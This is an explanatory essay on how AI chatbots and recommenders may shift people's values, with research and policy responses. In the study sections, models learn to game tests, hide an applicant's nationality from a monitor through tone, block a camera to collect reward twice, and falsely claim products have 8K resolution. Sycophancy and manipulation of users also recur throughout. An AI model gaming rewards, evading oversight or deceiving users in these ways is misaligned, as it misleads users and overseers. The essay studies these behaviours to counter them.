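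The researchers then simulated the loop with opinions on four claims from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One claim was that population decline will be good for future generations. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinion and announced a combined view, and the simulated people revised theirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four claims. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and had given them no new evidence, so nothing in the simulation counteracted the loop. Because the same model played everyone, its own leanings may also explain some of the agreement.

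Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, on a website other than ChatGPT's own. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. They measured diversity by how far apart two random concepts were in the tree, and focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

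| Test | What happened to diversity |
|---|---|
| Users of GPT-4, over time | Fell |
| Users of GPT-3.5, over time | Rose |
| When a new version replaced an old one (three dates) | The trend turned downwards each time |
| The most active 1% of users, followed individually | New versions went with a fall, but chance could explain it (*p* = 0.07) |

The version changes are the most interesting result, because most other influences on users change gradually and wouldn't shift the trend on those dates. But other measures of diversity gave mixed results for one of the three dates, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People may have stopped making some requests because a new version refused them or handled them badly. People who no longer ask a chatbot about religion may also still disagree about it as much as before. The data are weak evidence for lock-in, but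 they give the companies a reason to check their own records, which are far better.

### Culture that no longer depends on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden AI takeover. It describes culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas and practices compete to spread. Until now, all of them have needed people to adopt them and pass them on. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But a practice that ruined the community following it usually disappeared too, which limited how harmful a culture could become.

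That limit would weaken if AI systems created culture, passed it on and selected what survived. An ideology could then keep spreading no matter how badly its human followers fared. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to adopt such systems willingly, because AI can supply patience and affection that are scarce among humans, and because people who abstain lose more once everyone else takes part. Societies have slowly learned to be wary of spam and online radicalisation. They would have less time to develop similar "antibodies" if AI systems could test new variants of an ideology far faster than people can.

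The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so descriptions of Sydney entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it persists partly because language models can easily reproduce it.

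In the milder of the paper's two scenarios, human culture thrives but matters less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now use modern tools to reach wider audiences while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. They accept that this outcome isn't obviously bad in itself. In the extreme scenario, AI-driven culture becomes a superstimulus far stronger than today's social media and can reliably override people's judgement and values.

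*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This may not hold, because a society with decaying institutions might also struggle to keep improving its AI. Historically, culture's dependence on human hosts also limited harmful culture less than the argument may suggest, as Kulveit and colleagues partly concede when they call the limit imperfect. It protected communities from collapse but did much less for the people those communities exploited. Slavery, for example, lasted for thousands of years in societies that prospered from it.

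### Would our ancestors have called it drift?

Slavery also makes it harder to condemn future values, because respectable people took it for granted for much of history. Many sixteenth-century Europeans believed that tolerating heresy endangered souls, and they would have seen a modern city where Christians, Muslims and atheists live side by side as a moral collapse. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures.

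If our ancestors' disapproval of the abolition of slavery doesn't prove that it was harmful, our disapproval of some future society doesn't prove that it has gone wrong. Our approval of abolition doesn't prove that it was progress either, because we grew up in the world it produced. A sceptic can add that every generation leaves the future to people whose values it can't predict, and is mostly content to do so.

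The way a moral change came about can be evidence of whether it was progress, even though the sceptic is right that disapproval from outside doesn't prove harm. Abolitionists had to argue in public against people who profited from slavery, and formerly enslaved people described what it had been like. Some other moral beliefs spread because acting on them produces what looks like evidence for them. In *Naturalizing Moral Regression*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell describe a group that wrongly thinks its neighbours are hostile and treats them accordingly. The neighbours respond in kind, which seems to confirm the original belief. The chatbot loop has the same defect, because a user's own opinion comes back looking like independent support.

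Slavery in the United States ended through a civil war, though, and few people think less of abolition for that. A bad process is a reason to re-examine a value, but the value may survive the examination, as Elsa's love of jazz did.

If some communities use different AI systems, or none, they provide outsiders who would otherwise be missing, and people can compare the communities to see where their values differ. But variety isn't good in itself. A country where half the people defend slavery has more moral diversity than one where nobody does, so a fall in diversity like the one Qiu and colleagues looked for could mean either lock-in or progress.

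They also doubt that personalised chatbots would solve the problem, since these would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But their own formula suggests personalisation would help. With one person and one chatbot, *N* is 2, so λ₁λ₂ must exceed 1 for the problem to arise, which means at least one side must trust the other more than itself. When 100 people share a chatbot, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

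A society could also worry less about recognising progress if it kept the ability to change its mind. *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (2025) warns that fixed objectives could freeze present-day moral limitations into more capable systems, and recommends treating ethical principles as uncertain and still evolving. If someone had fixed a machine's values in 1700, those values might well have included acceptance of slavery. Hardly anyone wants slavery to be easy to restore, though, so it seems more important to keep people free to reopen moral arguments than to make every outcome easy to undo.

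Some standards don't depend on anyone's moral opinions. One participant in an online discussion proposed asking whether people could still survive in the wild and rebuild a civilisation. Someone with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre would fail this test, however contented they were. But the test would detect only extreme cases, since slaveholding societies would have passed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest comparing how cultures affect human welfare. That would detect more cases, but people would have to agree on what welfare is and whose counts.

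### Would reflection bring people back?

The danger drift poses to a society depends partly on whether people tend to correct their own moral mistakes. On one view, people who start with any of a broad range of values will move towards the same good values as they reflect. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* makes a similar claim about AI, that a system nearly aligned with human values would want to help people and so should converge on those values fully. The essay proposes defining human values by evolved psychology, but that psychology presumably includes a taste for status and a fear of outsiders as well as kindness.

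Dai is more pessimistic in his essay "Morality is Scary". He endorses a description of ordinary morality as a game in which people display virtue to gain status. Players may reward moral certainty, shun dissenters and choose advisers who tell them they are right. These habits also govern how people reflect, so more reflection might only produce better defences of what they already think. Dai has since added that people seldom discuss this aspect of morality because admitting to it lowers their status.

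Others also doubt there is one basin. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* called it simply false that all human values would end up in the same place. Althaus, in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, worries that malevolence and ideological fanaticism could survive even if humanity deliberated for a long time. A researcher more sympathetic to the basin view suggested it may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. For example, people might recover from a mistaken belief about animals but not from a settled refusal to hear objections.

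Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an AI system pushes a community's values 2 points a year away from what its members would hold on reflection, for ten years, and then stops. In one case, reflection closes a fifth of the existing gap each year, and in the other, nothing closes it.

| | Gap after ten years of influence | Gap ten years after it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection closes a fifth of the gap each year | 8.9 | 1.0 |
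| Nothing closes the gap | 20 | 20 |

Even in the first case, the community recovers only after the influence stops. If the influence continued, the gap would level off at 10. If the system also discouraged reflection, so that reflection closed only a twentieth of the gap each year, the gap would grow towards 40. Someone who believes in the basin therefore still has reason to worry about AI systems that people use every day for decades.

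If there is a broad basin, communities with very different values should become more alike given time, good information and free discussion, and a community that has been misled should recover once the misleading stops. If Dai is right, communities will instead keep moving towards whatever earns status among their members, and may never converge. Dai thinks the solution is a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy well, that yields a method of reflection so convincing that everyone accepts it. But if AI systems had become persuasive enough to win acceptance for a bad method, universal acceptance would be a poor test.

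The spread of abolition fits the idea of a basin, and the return of persecution in once-tolerant societies fits Dai's view. Neither example settles the matter, because countries copied and coerced one another, leaving few independent trials. Communities that reflected separately would provide better evidence, but if they all consulted the same chatbot, their agreement might only reflect its answers.

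## What can reduce the pressure on people's values?

Developers and lawmakers can try to weaken AI systems' influence on people's values before anyone knows whether societies correct their own moral mistakes. They can change what training rewards, how developers collect feedback, what companies promise about their products, and what the law allows. Two partial measures already mentioned are filtering harmful conversations out of training data and setting numerical limits on influence.

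### Leaving changes in people out of the score

The system in the earlier example converts Bob because Bob gives higher ratings once he has been influenced. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a reward that ignores any gain made this way. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if designers can't easily say what would be good for it and a system could easily do harm by steering it. Designers estimate how the delicate part would have developed if the system had followed some default behaviour, then calculate the reward as if it had developed that way.

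In their simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its score as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path.

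In Bob's case, the delicate part is his outlook and the default is to do nothing, which leaves him natural. Over three steps, the scores are:

| Plan | Real-time reward | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories at every step | 100 | −300 |
| Do nothing | 30 | 30 |

For preferences, this amounts to the natural shifts reward described earlier, and it can still change people as a side effect. Suppose a cousin converts Bob. Bob now rates conspiracy material at 100, so the system shows him some. That keeps him converted until the next step, when the system does the same again, so he stays converted even though the system never gains from the conversion itself.

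Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought it fair to earn loyalty through good service. Interests drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But interests still drifted, because the simulation makes readers more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

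The method is therefore safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm, a property the researchers call stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because these preferences already withstand pressure from many directions. That is plausible for someone who hears many sides, but less so for someone like Eugene Torres, who cut off his family on his chatbot's advice. Developers also need a model of how people would have changed without the system, because experiments alone can't identify these effects over several steps.

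### Rewarding one step at a time

A different change to the objective stops a system from learning long schemes at all. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, train an agent to maximise only

r^I + r^A

at each step. Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action can pay off by making later rewards easier to get. Under MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), an early action pays off only if the overseer can see why it is a good idea.

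The researchers tested this on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and its code did badly on better tests. With MONA, it got a lower score in training but wrote better programs.

In the other task, the model decided on made-up loan applications. The researchers had arranged the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. In a monitored first step, the model had to rewrite each application without the nationality. It then decided from the rewritten version alone. Ordinary training taught it to convey the nationality through tone. For example, it described a teacher's finances favourably when she was Welsh, but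 stressed how little money she had to spare when she was English. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

A third test used a simple grid where an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. The fully short-sighted agent left the camera alone, while agents that optimised further ahead blocked it.

This would help against a chatbot that spends twenty exchanges wearing down a user's resistance to earn the ratings that follow. It would do little for the novelist, because each compliment earned its own thumbs-up without any long-term plan, and a year of separately rewarded compliments could change her as much as a plan would. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix sycophancy in single replies. It also leaves the agent with a reason to influence whoever gives the approval. They don't recommend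 it for today's systems, because it also keeps an agent from learning good strategies that people wouldn't have thought of.

### Rating advice after the result

Changing the feedback may do more to reduce the pressure from single replies. Someone who has just talked to a shopping chatbot rates it partly on how well she expects her purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by overselling. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let the rater see a consequence before giving the rating. Making people live with bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so a language model simulates what the user decides and what happens next. The model can predict what happens without seeing what the chatbot said, so exaggerating doesn't make the simulated product any better.

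In the main experiments, a chatbot knew the features of three products and a simulated user had to ask about them. The researchers scored the user's "true utility" as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that failed her requirement. If the product met her requirement, the score was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price she paid. A shopper who paid $1,250 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,000 would score 0.8. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

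The researchers then recruited 200 people, gave them a requirement, and had each of them question one of two models, which answered with replies generated in advance.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
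| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would see no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The benefit also carried over to tests outside shopping, although it was small on one measure of sycophancy. The score there was 0.667, compared with 0.685 before any of this training and 0.700 after training on immediate ratings.

Everyone in the study had a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, and the method's mathematics also assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed. Hindsight therefore corrects false expectations but not changes in what users value. If the chatbot had persuaded a shopper to care more about the brand than the picture, she might have been just as pleased a month later. The soothed Alice would also give her assistant the highest rating in hindsight.

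The DeepMind and Princeton teams disagree about whether feedback should depend on consequences. In the loan task, the MONA researchers tried basing approval on what a frozen copy of the model then decided, instead of on an overseer's opinion of the plan. The model went back to hinting at nationality, because the hints now improved the result. They conclude that feedback based on outcomes gives a system an incentive to arrange those outcomes. Hindsight ratings still look better for a shopping assistant, which does most of its damage by overselling in one conversation. The objection is stronger for a system that works alone for weeks and can affect the evidence people later use to judge it.

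### Asking people what they would endorse

A feed can also ask its users what they want to see more of, instead of inferring it from what they watch. *Compass* (2026) tested a tool that asks people to reflect on this while they scroll. Among people who used it, content that matched what they had said they wanted more of made up 49.3% of their feeds, compared with 20.3% in the comparison group. This content also took up 58.7% of their watch time, compared with 21.0%. They felt significantly more in control of the feed. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but chance could explain both differences. The *p*-value for the gap between 49.3% and 20.3% was 0.009, which is high for such a large difference and suggests that the study had few participants.

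Letting people tell a platform what they want to see helps those who keep watching things they would rather not, because they can ask for something else. It wouldn't help a retired teacher if the videos she watches have already changed her values, because she would ask for more of them. The platform could show her how her answers differ from those she gave a year earlier, but she would have to decide for herself which answers were better.

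### What companies promise

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. According to The Decoder, the February 2025 version said that models should act like a "firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise. The GPT-4o update that flattered users came out two months later, so the written policy didn't prevent sycophancy.

The company has since added to the document. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using the models for large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document also commits the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" matters because OpenAI decides which time counts as beneficial. Avoiding sycophancy is a default that users and developers can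 change, not a hard rule. The company updated the document again on 18 August 2026, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists clearer principles on how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 of its clauses, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These figures come from OpenAI itself, and the model that graded the replies also got the highest score. The test has fewer than three conversations per clause, all of them short, so it could hardly detect a chatbot that becomes more flattering over months. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't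 weight clauses by importance.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training its model Claude. Under the constitution, Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage people to use or rely on it more than is good for them. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Joe Carlsmith, one of the lead authors, is the philosopher with doubts about idealised reflection. In the preface, reproduced in the blog post *Claude's Constitution; Anthropic, January 21, 2026* (2026), Anthropic promises to be open about the ways Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions.

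Outsiders have discussed these promises more than they have tested them. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, for example, comments on sycophancy in long conversations but doesn't test compliance. The study of quarrels by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to an outside check, but it didn't test any company's policy clause by clause.

Companies may find these promises hard to keep, because people in the same study preferred the sycophantic chatbot. A company that makes its chatbot more candid may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, as in the competition Yudkowsky described for candy and games. Companies also write these documents themselves and can change them. Publishing them still has some value, because a journalist or former employee can point to the promise a company has broken.

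### What the law prohibits

A law binds a company's competitors too. The main European rule is Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. To show that a system breaks its rule on manipulation, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
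2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The novelist's case would probably fail. She did make a decision when she left her writing group, but a regulator would have to show that the flattery caused it and that losing the group did her significant harm. It would also be hard to call the flattery purposeful if it emerged from training on ratings.

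While the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, argued that it should also prohibit AI systems from purposefully and materially distorting people's preferences. They reasoned that a system could change what someone wants long before this affects what they do, by which time nobody would connect the two. The final text still refers only to behaviour.

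They also suggest a test for purpose that doesn't require finding a plan inside the system. Under this test, a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The test would help with a recommender system that predicts how its choices will affect a user's future clicks, but less with a chatbot that learned to flatter without predicting anything about its users. Franklin and colleagues define a preference broadly, as any mental process that brings about liking or disliking. With a definition this broad, a regulator would need a way to distinguish distortion from advertising, education and ordinary changes of taste.

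California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots and focuses on disclosure and safety. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users known to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Compliance with these duties is much easier to check than a change in someone's values, but an operator could meet all of them with a chatbot that constantly flatters its users. An early version of the bill would also have required steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage heavier use, but legislators removed that requirement.

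China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 came closer to addressing values than either Western law. It prohibited providers from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social contact, controlling their psychology or making them addicted, and it called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Regulators can apply a ban on design goals before anyone has proved that a product caused harm. But enforcing the ban requires evidence of what a company intended, and a company that trains its AI on engagement can make users dependent without ever writing that down as a goal.

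### Is protection from influence paternalistic?

Adults are entitled to like flattery, spend their evenings with a chatbot and change their minds about what matters. A regulator or developer who steps in to protect their values has to decide which changes are bad, and may just prefer the values people had before. This objection to stepping in is especially strong against a government that already controls what its citizens read. It also applies to a company that makes its chatbot withhold comfort because the company thinks users ought to want criticism.

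Farquhar and colleagues offer a partial reply. They agree that it may be unethical for designers to rank people's preferences, which is one reason they don't reward a system for producing the right ones. A path-specific objective also leaves people free to change their preferences in response to friends, books or second thoughts. Similarly, OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's idea of what is good for society.

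The reply still relies on some judgements about what is good for people. Somebody has to decide that readers' interests are delicate and their loyalty isn't, and choose the default against which to measure a change. A system with no reason to change people's tastes also wouldn't help a man who wants to learn to like mushrooms, unless its designers made an exception for changes that users ask for. That exception seems right. It suggests that the objection is strong when an informed adult is refused something he has asked for, such as a companion that is always kind to him, and much weaker when a company is stopped from profiting by a change he never asked for and doesn't know about.
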